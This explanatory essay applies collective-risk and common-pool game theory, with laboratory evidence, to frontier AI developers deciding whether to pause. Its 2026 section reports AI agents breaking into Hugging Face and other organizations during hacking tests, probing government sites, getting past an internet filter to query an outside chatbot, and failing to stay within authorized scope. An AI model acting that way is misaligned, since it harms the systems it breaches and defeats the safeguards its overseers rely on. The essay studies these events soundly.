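# How competition over frontier AI differs from the climate collective-risk game

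## The climate game and its assumptions

A collective-risk game is a laboratory game in which members of a group pay into a common fund. If their payments fall short of a target, they lose most of their money, either for certain or with some probability. Each member does best if the others pay. Economists and psychologists use the game to study climate cooperation because countries face a similar choice. Each country bears the cost of cutting its own emissions, while all countries share the benefit. If the cuts add up to too little, the climate may pass a point beyond which the damage is severe and irreversible.

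*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) names the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI as a problem of this kind, alongside climate action and pandemic response. On this view, the companies building the most capable AI systems, and the states that host them, could together cross a point at which AI becomes catastrophic, and all of them would be better off stopping short. Nearly two decades of experiments with the game may help predict whether they will stop, if the game's rules fit their situation.

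### Six players and €120

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a fund. If the fund held €120 at the end, half the group's money, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it held less, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the treatment.

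Ten groups played at each level of risk. At 90%, five of them reached the target. At 50% one did, and at 10% none.

Expected payoffs explain most of this pattern. A player who pays €2 every round, in a group where the others do the same, ends with €20 for certain. If that player pays nothing while the others carry on, the group misses its target by €20, and the player holds €40 that may be lost. That €40 is worth an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. On average, then, paying nothing is worse than contributing at 90% risk, equally good at 50% and better at 10%. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the game, accordingly puts the threshold at 50%, above which reaching the target is the best outcome.

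What the arithmetic leaves open is why half of the groups failed at 90%. The answer lies in what each player expects of the others, and game theorists have a term for sets of choices that fit together in this respect. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Here are one player's average earnings at 90% risk:

| | The other five pay in €100 | The other five pay in nothing |
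|---|---|---|
| You pay in €20 | €20 | €2 |
| You pay in nothing | €4 | €4 |

If the others pay (the left-hand column), you do better to pay, ending with €20 rather than €4. If they don't, you do better to keep your money, ending with €4 rather than €2. So "everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are both equilibria, and a group can get stuck in either. At 10% risk, when the others pay, you get €20 for paying and €36 for not paying, so of these two only "nobody pays" is still an equilibrium.

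Fernández Domingos and colleagues give a compact formula for a simpler version, in which members play once and either contribute a fixed share c of their money or contribute nothing. If r is the risk of losing everything when the group fails, contributing pays when

r × Piv > c,

where Piv is the probability that exactly enough others contribute for one's own contribution to decide the matter. Put in Milinski's numbers. The fair share is half the endowment, so c = 0.5, and at a risk of 90% a player has to be about 56% sure of being decisive before paying makes sense. Someone who suspects that two of the other five are shirking is nowhere near that sure.

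Communication seems to remove much of this doubt. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) kept the groups of six, the €40 and the ten rounds, but replaced the 90% chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 90%. It also let players propose a non-binding total for the group before rounds 1 and 6. All ten groups that knew the target reached it. The expected loss is the same in both designs, so the proposals probably explain the improvement. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten could also announce targets and pledges, and all ten groups avoided the loss even when nobody knew beforehand whether it would be €10, €20 or something in between.

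### Two games for two players

In all these cases the players knew the target. To see what happens when they do not, strip the game down to two players. Each holds €10 and can pay €4 or nothing. A disaster would take €6 from each of them. Suppose both know that preventing it takes both payments. Each cell gives your earnings and then the other player's:

| | Other pays | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
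| You pay | €6, €6 | €0, €4 |
| You keep | €4, €0 | €4, €4 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player also cooperates. "Pay, pay" and "keep, keep" are both equilibria, but both players prefer "pay, pay", so they agree on the outcome they want and only need to trust each other to cooperate.

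Now change one thing. Neither player knows how much is needed, and each payment removes half of the danger. A single payment therefore leaves both players with an expected loss of €3:

| | Other pays | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | €6, €6 | €3, €7 |
| You keep | €7, €3 | €4, €4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping your money earns €1 more whether the other player pays (€7 against €6) or doesn't (€4 against €3). The only equilibrium is for both players to keep their money and end up with €4 each, although they would have €6 each if both paid. The endowments, the cost of contributing and the size of the disaster are the same in both tables, and only the players' knowledge of the target differs.

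### Deriving the dividing line

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) worked out how much uncertainty about the tipping point turns a stag hunt (they use the broader term "coordination game") into a prisoner's dilemma.

Their model has N identical countries and two ways of cutting emissions. Technology A, ordinary abatement, costs cA per unit but has a limited capacity. Technology B costs cB per unit, which is much more; one can think of machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Every unit that any country cuts gives each country a benefit b, because it slows gradual warming. The costs and benefits stand in the order

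cB > bN > cA > b.

A cheap cut costs a country more than the country itself gets back (cA > b) but less than all countries together get back (bN > cA). An expensive cut costs more than even the whole group gains from reducing gradual warming (cB > bN). Without a tipping point, then, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma over the cheap cuts, and no country should use technology B.

The tipping point changes that. To avoid it, total cuts Q must reach a threshold that lies somewhere between Qmin and Qmax, with every value in the range equally likely. Cheap cuts alone cannot get even to Qmin. If total cuts fall short of the threshold, every country loses X. A country that cuts qA units with technology A and qB units with technology B can therefore expect, for totals within the range,

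bQ − cA·qA − cB·qB − X·[1 − (Q − Qmin)/(Qmax − Qmin)].

The bracket is the probability of catastrophe, which falls from one to zero as Q moves from Qmin to Qmax.

Suppose that every other country does its full share, so that the group would arrive at Qmax and complete safety. Will the remaining country do its share as well? Its last expensive unit costs cB. The unit returns b, and it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/(Qmax − Qmin), which is worth X/(Qmax − Qmin) to that country. Cutting the unit pays only if

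b + X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB,

or, rearranged,

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(cB − b).

The payoff is linear across the range, so the same comparison holds for every other expensive unit. If the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the right-hand side, full cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is doing nothing. If the range is wider, doing nothing is the only equilibrium, even when all countries would gain by cooperating.

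The formula does not include the expected value of the threshold, so a demanding target does not by itself strengthen the incentive to free-ride. It does not include the number of countries either. The tolerable uncertainty grows in proportion to the loss X. The calculation works only because a country's own unit is certain to lower the probability of the loss by a known amount, and the country would bear that loss itself.

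### Five hundred students

For the experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg set X at €15, cB at €1 and b at €0.05, which puts the dividing line at 15/0.95, or about 15.8 poker chips. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1 from an operating fund of €11. An additional €20 was set aside in another account so that nobody could lose money overall.

The experiment used 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. The instructions did not mention climate. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Players then bought their chips once, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the threshold. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every treatment, and only the width of its range differed.

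With a range from 140 to 160, complete safety takes 160 chips, or 16 per player. If all ten players buy 16, each earns €12 on top of the €20. If one player buys only the ten cheap chips, the group has 154 and faces a 30% chance of catastrophe, but that player still earns €13.20 on average on top of the €20. The player saves €6 on expensive chips and loses an average of €4.80 through the added risk and smaller benefits. If all ten players reason this way, the group has 100 chips, catastrophe is certain and each player earns nothing beyond the €20. A €1 chip in this treatment is worth €0.80 to the person who buys it and €8 to the group.

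| Range of the threshold | Expected return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Mean group contribution (chips) | Players who gave what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
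| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The break comes between a width of 10 and a width of 20, which matches the derivation. No group in the 140-to-160 treatment escaped, and the best finished on 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range. Students in the wider treatments pledged about as much as the rest, 15 or 16 chips, but did not keep their pledges. When asked why they had pledged, most of those in the widest treatment said they had wanted to get others to contribute.

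The results did not match the theory perfectly. Of the ten groups with the 145-to-155 range, six left themselves a 20% to 70% chance of catastrophe. The lack of an obvious fair share may have contributed, since 155 chips do not divide evenly among ten people. In the treatments with wider ranges, players gave much more than the zero that self-interest implies, partly because cheap chips cost almost nothing. The experiment also had only ten groups per treatment, and the players met only once.

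*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, returned to groups of six playing ten rounds, with 240 people in Australia. Groups that faced a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240 contributed $101 on average, although the equilibrium for self-interested players was about $11. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132, and their average rose to $124. When the range narrowed only to between $84 and $156, contributions did not differ reliably from those of groups that had received no news. The $108 to $132 warning made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably so. As the model implies, narrowing the range helps if it goes far enough. But people who can watch one another over ten rounds do not act purely out of self-interest, even when the range is too wide for the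 model to predict cooperation.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* explains why fear of a tipping point can lead countries to cooperate. When the threshold is certain enough and the stakes are high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". No court or treaty body has to punish a free rider, because a country whose free riding pushes the climate past the threshold suffers the damage too. When the threshold is too uncertain or the stakes are too low, this penalty no longer deters free riding, and another penalty is needed. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

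### What "danger point" means for AI

In the competition over frontier AI, a small number of developers try to match or overtake their rivals. These developers are companies or state projects that train AI models at or near the frontier, which is the capability of the most advanced system any of them has. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. The obstacle is that each developer may expect the others to press ahead.

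In AI, the danger point is the level of capability, relative to the state of safety, beyond which a catastrophe may follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this for two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A is the capability frontier, X is the level of capability that safety work can currently handle (not the size of the loss, as above), and D = A − X is the gap between them. There is no risk while D is zero or less. Once D is positive, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs per unit of time given that none has occurred yet. The hazard may jump when the frontier passes the safety level, and it can grow with D. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

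Crossing the danger point in this model therefore exposes firms to a continuing risk of disaster rather than causing one immediately. If the hazard were a constant 5% a year, for example, two firms that stayed beyond the danger point for ten years would have about a 61% chance of coming through unharmed. They could also return to safety by pausing until X caught up, but the risk would continue while they waited. In the climate experiments, the players add up the chips once, at the end, and either escape or don't.

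Nobody knows where the danger point for frontier AI lies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, generally accepted thresholds for when the risks of frontier models become severe, although governments made defining them a goal at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments there, and companies have since published frameworks with capability levels that are supposed to trigger precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the definitions of these levels as largely qualitative. For example, "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon is a real worry, but the phrase gives no number that anyone could enforce.

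That is a worse position than any in the experiment with 500 students, where even the players with the widest range knew its ends and that every value was equally likely. A closer match is a treatment that Dannenberg and colleagues call ambiguity. Before the game, they sent one participant to another room to distribute 52 balls over 13 possible thresholds however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. The players then had to contribute without knowing the odds, which the experimenters did not know either. This form of uncertainty damaged cooperation the most. Taken by itself, the comparison with climate gives reason for pessimism about restraint among AI developers.

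Writers on AI also use "threshold" for a different quantity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Its catastrophic threshold is the level of risk above which a state does better to pause, and each state has its own, which depends on what it fears from its rival. The danger point depends on the technology, or at least on the technology and the level of safety together, and is the same for both states.

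### Six assumptions

Most economists who model AI competition have not started from the climate game. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, builds on the theory of patent races, in which competitors aim to finish first. This is a reason to doubt that results from the climate game carry over to AI, but it does not show which of them fail. Finding that out requires examining the assumptions behind the dividing line.

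It depends on more than the size of the range. The inequality also assumes that each unit has a fixed price, that nothing offsets the loss, that every player's units count equally, and that Qmin and Qmax stay fixed while the players decide. Climate experiments have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, for example, reports a version of Milinski and colleagues' game, at 90% risk, in which players started with sums from €20 to €60 instead of €40 each. But the players still paid into a fund and had nothing to gain from disaster.

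The table sets out six assumptions, the work each does in the climate result, and the reason to doubt it for AI.

| Assumption | In the climate experiments | What it contributes to the result | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players pay in from an endowment | Each buys chips out of €11 | It fixes the price of cooperating | A developer that holds back gives up capability |
| Crossing only harms | Every player loses €15 | No gain offsets the loss | A developer that crosses first may win a prize |
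| The total counts, not who contributed | Any 150 chips will do | Each player's unit shifts the odds equally | The leading developer may set the danger alone |
| Players are many and alike | Six or ten people, usually with equal sums | One inequality describes all of them | Developers are few and unequal |
| All have the same information | Everyone knows the rules and sees the pledges | All can tell which game they are in | Developers can hide their best systems |
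| Nature fixes the threshold | A spinning wheel picks it after everyone has paid | The range stays put while players choose | Safety research may move the danger point |

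## Restraint means giving up capability, not paying into a fund

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, an expensive chip costs €1 no matter how many chips the other nine players have bought. It counts toward the total at once, whoever buys it. In the ten-round versions, everyone also sees after each round who paid what.

Restraint by an AI developer differs on each of these points. A developer that delays a training run for a month pays nothing and may even save on electricity, but it loses the profit a better model would have earned in that month and any ground it cedes to rivals that kept going. The second loss depends on the rivals. The pause doesn't add to a total that everyone can see. Rivals see only that no new model has appeared, which would also be the case if the run had failed or the developer were keeping a finished model to itself. The developer can also end its pause the next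 day, whereas a chip paid into the fund stays there.

### The price of a pause

One can write the cost of a pause as an absolute loss plus a relative loss:

C = p·t + v·(t − s).

Suppose you forgo $10 million in profit for each week you pause, and each week you fall behind your rival costs you another $30 million. A four-week pause then costs you $40 million if your rival also pauses for four weeks, and $160 million if your rival carries on.

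That isn't quite the comparison a developer makes, though. It compares pausing with carrying on, and carrying on while the rival pauses brings a lead. Say that a four-week lead is worth $20 million. Your results, leaving safety aside for the moment, are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | −$40 million | −$160 million |
| You carry on | +$20 million | $0 |

Pausing leaves you $60 million worse off than carrying on if the rival pauses, and $160 million worse off if it doesn't. If your pause also lowers your own expected loss from a catastrophe by $100 million, pausing is worthwhile only if the rival pauses too. This makes the game a stag hunt, as the climate game is, but for a different reason. In the climate game, a chip always costs the same, and the other players matter because they decide whether the target is within reach. Here the rival's choice changes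 how much a pause costs you, while the safety benefit stays the same.

Much depends on a four-week lead being worth only $20 million. If it were worth $120 million, as much as a four-week lag costs, pausing would cost you $160 million whether or not your rival paused. A rival's pause would spare you the lag, but it would also raise the payoff from carrying on by the same amount. With the same $100 million of safety benefit per pause, the two developers would be in a prisoner's dilemma, although each would end up $160 million better off if both paused than if neither did. So a joint pause can cost everyone little and still fail. It is easier to sustain when the cost of a lag exceeds the value of a lead.

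### Cheap energy and carbon leakage

A climate economist could object that the fund is a poor model of climate policy too. A country usually cuts its emissions by burning less coal and gas, so it gives up cheap energy rather than paying into a fund. Aflaki (2010), in *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, treats a country that sticks with cheap coal as a standard example of overusing a shared resource. *Modelling the global climate change problem*, a chapter of CORE Econ's introductory economics textbook, also has no fund. China and the United States each choose between restricting emissions and carrying on as usual.

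The objection is largely right. The common account and the fixed price are features of the laboratory game. Their nearest counterpart in the real climate problem is carbon removal, Barrett and Dannenberg's technology B, where a country just pays and the result counts in full whoever paid.

There is also some evidence that countries have treated cutting emissions as giving up gains. *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene* (Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss, 2026) models two blocs of countries, each deciding how far to put carbon-intensive growth first, and tests which game best reproduces global emissions from 1850 to 2022. The prisoner's dilemma fit well, and so did the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to hold back but would rather hold back alone than have neither do so. The stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to, fit poorly. The study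 is a preprint, and its model is crude because it reduces the world to two players and fits them to a single curve. If it is right, free riding has been a bigger obstacle to cutting emissions than lack of trust.

Their model separates two motives that are also useful here. Greed is what a player gains by exploiting another's restraint, and fear is what a player loses by holding back alone. In the stag hunt between the two developers above, with the $100 million included, greed is −$40 million and fear is $60 million. Greed turns positive if the value of a lead rises enough.

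One difference between AI and real climate policy, as opposed to the laboratory game, is that energy has substitutes. A country that closes its coal plants can still have electricity. According to CORE Econ, renewable energy is now the cheapest option in some regions, so restricting emissions there costs no more than carrying on, and restraint needs no cooperation. An AI developer has no safer substitute for the same frontier capability, so it can only wait for safety to catch up or help it do so.

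The other difference is that a developer that pauses alone loses position to its rivals, while a country's power stations do not become less useful because another country burns more coal. Carbon leakage is the main exception, and the closest parallel in climate policy to that lost position. When one country makes its steelworks pay for emissions, some production moves to countries that don't, and the first country loses jobs, sales and part of the climate benefit. If it cuts 100 tonnes and 20 reappear abroad, it has paid to cut 100 but global emissions have fallen by only 80.

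Leakage is a limited problem, however. It affects heavy industries that sell on world markets, while home heating, driving and most electricity generation stay where they are. Governments can also charge for the carbon in imports, as the European Union has begun to do for steel, cement and a few other goods. But most of a leading developer's customers could switch to a rival, and there is no border between the two developers where anyone could collect a charge.

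### Taking from a pool of unknown size

A player who keeps €20 out of €40 has given €20, so giving and holding back may seem to be the same thing. Schuch, Nhim and Richter (2025), in *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*, tested whether about 300 villagers in Cambodia treated them alike. Each member of a group of three divided six banknotes between a private envelope and a group envelope. Some groups heard that everyone would get a bonus if the group envelopes held at least nine notes in total, and others heard that everyone would get it if the private envelopes held no more than nine in total. Since each group had eighteen notes, the two rules are identical.

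People behaved differently in the two versions. When the task was to give enough, 80% of participants were in groups that earned the bonus, compared with 57% when the task was to avoid keeping too much. Players in the second version also overestimated their partners' cooperation, by about one note on average, while players in the first version underestimated it. Earlier experiments had conflicting results, and one found more cooperation when the task was to hold back, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the overestimate is worrying for AI, because a developer that expects too much restraint from its rivals will think it can hold back less itself.

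Schuch's groups knew where the threshold was. In a separate set of experiments by psychologists and economists, older than the climate game, players take from a common pool without knowing how much it holds. Each player asks for some number of tokens. If the requests add up to no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. This is a closer match for competition over AI because in both, nobody contributes to a fund, cooperating means taking less, each player keeps the gains from what it takes, and overshooting an unknown limit ruins everyone.

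What should a self-interested player ask for? Suppose the pool is equally likely to be any size between α and β, and the other players together ask for Y. Your request x succeeds with probability (β − Y − x)/(β − α), so your expected payoff is

x·(β − Y − x)/(β − α).

This is largest when x equals β − Y − x, which means you ask for half of what would be left if the pool were at its maximum size. If all n players reason this way, each asks for β/(n + 1). That amount doesn't depend on the bottom of the range, so widening the range around the same average raises β and increases requests.

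If five players know that a pool holds 500 tokens, the fair request is 100 each. If the pool could hold anywhere from 250 to 750, the self-interested request is 125 each. The total of 625 then exceeds the pool three times out of four, so each player can expect to earn about 31 tokens. If each asked for 75, the total would exceed the pool only one time in four, and each could expect 56. When the range is no wider than α/n, where α is the guaranteed minimum and n is the number of players, the equilibrium is instead for the players to share α equally. A little uncertainty should therefore make people more careful, and a lot should make them less careful.

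Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, ran this game with groups of five for thirty rounds, with an average pool of 500 tokens and ranges of 0, 500 and 1,000. As the range widened, players asked for more, expected the others to ask for more, and overestimated the pool. Players also considered fairness. According to Mantilla (2018), *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, a survey of 33 such studies, a player who earned twice as much per token asked for only about 70% as many tokens. The predicted dip at narrow ranges has weaker support. When the same researchers tried ranges as small as 10 and 70, only 31 of 60 players followed the pattern.

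Rivalry may not be the main reason for the large requests. In *Overharvesting of resources of unknown size*, Gustafsson, Biel and Gärling (1999) had one group of students guess the size of the pool while others made requests, some of them playing alone. Requests rose more with uncertainty than guesses did, and the presence of other players made little difference. Their preferred explanation is wishful thinking, in which people who want a large pool act as though they had one. In a companion study by the same researchers, *Outcome-desirability bias in resource management problems*, students who saw past pool sizes one after another requested more under high uncertainty, although their estimates of the pool did not change. The samples are small, and Mantilla also describes experiments in which only competitive and individualistic players asked for more as uncertainty grew, which points to selfishness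 instead. If wishful thinking contributes at all, a developer without any rivals could still go too far.

People do no better when overshooting ends the game. In *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014) had groups of six play for up to ten rounds, with a new pool size drawn each round, and ended the game as soon as the group's requests exceeded the pool. In one version the pool held between 150 and 850 tokens. If each player requested 25 tokens per round, the group could never exceed the pool, and each player would end with 250 tokens, close to the 274 that the best possible plan yields on average. In the self-interested equilibrium, each player requested about 117 tokens, which gave the group a 21% chance of surviving each round and each player an average total of about 31 tokens.

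Groups played this game thirty times, and 55% of the games ended in the first round. One game out of 300 lasted all ten rounds. When the range was narrower, from 270 to 730, 46% still ended in the first round. Groups did not last longer with practice. The experiment may be harsher than AI development, because each round had a new draw and getting through one gave players no information about the next. Still, every player could work out a safe amount to take, and none of the groups kept to it.

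Most of this evidence comes from groups of five or six. Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, tested 83 pairs, a group size closer to the number of leading developers, and again found that games lasted longer when players knew the size of the pool. They did not pay the participants, which weakens the result.

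Unknown odds did the most damage in Dannenberg and colleagues' fund experiment, but the evidence from taking games is more encouraging on this point. *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022) compared a known threshold, known odds and unknown odds in groups of six. Both kinds of uncertainty raised use of the pool and made collapse more frequent, but unknown odds were no worse than known ones. They were no better either, although Aflaki had shown theoretically that unknown odds could make people take less if they dislike such ambiguity enough. Letting players talk reduced collapses under both kinds of uncertainty. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* also reports that groups who knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as much as groups who knew its range. If AI is a taking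 game, a rough estimate of the danger point may do little good, and developers may gain more from agreeing among themselves than from waiting for better estimates of the odds.

The game still doesn't fully match AI competition, because a player's tokens lose no value when another player takes more. It includes the absolute loss from holding back but not the relative one. Developers probably face more pressure to take than these players did.

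### What developers gave up in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for the safeguards that more capable models require. It had previously pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition fits the formula above. A developer six weeks ahead can stop for four weeks and still be in front, so it avoids most of the relative loss, while a developer level with its rivals bears that loss in full. Anthropic gave up no capability by changing the policy, only its promise to pause whatever its rivals did. A player in the fund game can keep a similar promise to contribute, knowing in advance how much money it will take.

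OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did pause some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking abilities. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported OpenAI's announcement that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. In early August, OpenAI had also said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyber risk.

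Anthropic's restraint that month was also partial. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting outside tests of its models' hacking skills and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. It did not pause the rest of its training, so it kept most of its pace while it dealt with the work that had caused trouble or might.

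OpenAI's second pause went further. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead links the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's condition for resuming was confidence that it had additional safeguards in place.

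The largest visible sacrifice came days later. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI gave up whatever the release would have earned, for an indefinite period.

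Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident in OpenAI's training run, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). So OpenAI held back even though it stood to lose ground to a rival. This is evidence against the view that competition always keeps a developer from stopping first. It is weaker evidence that developers will accept losses to avoid a shared catastrophe, because each pause followed a problem in the developer's own systems, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers. A player in the fund game has no such private reason to contribute.

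The length of a pause also matters. In one pool experiment that Mantilla describes, players drawing water from a reservoir of unknown size were told it was almost empty. They drew less for three rounds and then returned to their old levels, apparently because the reservoir never ran dry and they took the warning for a false alarm. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. Its next alarm came 23 days later, and the pause that followed was broader than the first.

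## When crossing the danger point rewards the one who crosses

Nobody in the climate experiments gains from the catastrophe. A player who contributes too few chips saves a few euros, but if the group then falls short, that player loses €15 along with everyone else. In the competition over AI, the developer that crosses the danger point first may also gain something, such as a market to itself or, for a state, military superiority. The prize, V, is what a developer gains by reaching very advanced AI first and keeping control of it.

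### A prize in the climate game

Adding a prize to Barrett and Dannenberg's model takes one change. Suppose that the player whose shortfall pushes the group over the threshold loses X like everyone else, but also collects V. Crossing now costs that player only X − V, and the dividing line becomes

Qmax − Qmin ≤ (X − V)/(cB − b).

The formula and figures below extend Barrett and Dannenberg's model, using their parameters, to include a prize, which they did not study.

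In the treatment where the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, the last €1 chip returned €1.55 to its buyer without a prize: €0.05 from slower warming and €1.50 from a lower risk of losing €15. With a prize of €5.50, the buyer has €9.50 at stake, and the chip returns €0.05 + €0.95 = €1. If the prize is any larger, the chip returns less than €1 even when the other nine players do their full share, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

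When everyone knows that the threshold is 150, the formula sets the limit on the prize too high. At a width of zero it allows any prize up to €15, because it only covers a player dropping one chip. Dropping one chip from a known target already causes the catastrophe, so the player may as well drop the other fourteen. The fair share of ten cheap and five expensive chips costs €6 and returns €0.75 through slower warming, so dropping all of it saves €5.25. Cooperation therefore survives only if X − V is at least €5.25, which allows a prize of up to €9.75.

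Neither prize makes up for the catastrophe. A player who crosses, wins €9.75 and loses €15 ends up €5.25 worse off, but crosses anyway because the chips needed to avoid it would have cost as much. So a prize can end cooperation even if it is smaller than the damage. The students would probably have stopped cooperating at a smaller prize than the formula implies, since only four of the ten groups in the 145-to-155 treatment made themselves safe even without a prize.

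### Two developers and a break-even risk

The player who crosses the danger point in that game collects the prize even though the catastrophe happens. A developer that loses control of its system wins nothing, so for AI it makes more sense to assume that either someone wins the prize or the catastrophe happens, but not both.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 event at which people who work on AI safety discussed whether anyone should let AI systems design and build better successors. Some called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, and others disagreed. A small model shows when each side is right.

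Two developers each decide whether to build a very advanced system or hold back. If neither builds, both stay at the status quo, worth 0. If one of them builds, the system causes a catastrophe with probability p, and both get D, a large negative number. Otherwise, the builder gets W for winning and the other gets L for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. Your four possible payoffs are:

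- **Both hold back:** 0
- **Only you build:** (1 − p)W + pD
- **Only your rival builds:** (1 − p)L + pD
- **Both build:** (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD

If your rival holds back, you do better to build only if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|. Rearranging gives the break-even probability of doom,

p* = W/(W + |D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, p* is 1%, and if it is as bad as winning is good, p* is 50%.

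If your rival builds, you compare the last two payoffs. Both include pD, so it cancels, and building is better by (1 − p)(W − L)/2. This is positive whenever winning is better than losing, however bad doom would be.

Here are the payoffs for W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, with one risk below the 10% break-even and one above it:

| | 5% risk, rival holds back | 5% risk, rival builds | 20% risk, rival holds back | 20% risk, rival builds |
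|---|---|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| You build | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At 5% you do better to build whatever your rival does, and you both end up with −4.5 although you could both have had 0. That is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20% you do better to hold back if your rival does, which makes it a stag hunt. (At a very low risk, if winning is worth more than losing costs, both developers can even prefer a race to mutual restraint, and then there is no dilemma.)

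L, the payoff from losing, does not appear in p*, so the fear of losing to a rival, which is the usual argument for racing, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. At a 20% risk, if losing is worth −10, you need to be about 44% sure that your rival will hold back before you do better to hold back yourself, and this rises to about 62% if losing is worth −30.

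The break-even point also depends on each developer's estimates. If one thinks the risk is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%, the optimist will build, and the pessimist, knowing this, will build too.

### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. He argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether they deploy it.

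In his model, the first to deploy pays a cost I. If all goes well, it takes most of the value V, and the follower gets a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If it goes badly, both lose |D|. In the notation used above, the payoffs are:

- **Going first:** (1 − S)(1 − p)V − p|D| − I
- **Going second:** S(1 − p)V − p|D|

A player prefers to go first when the upper line is larger. Both lines contain p|D|, so it cancels, and what remains is

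V > I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − p)].

But going first is profitable in itself only if V exceeds (I + p|D|)/[(1 − S)(1 − p)], which does depend on the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region. Inside it, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

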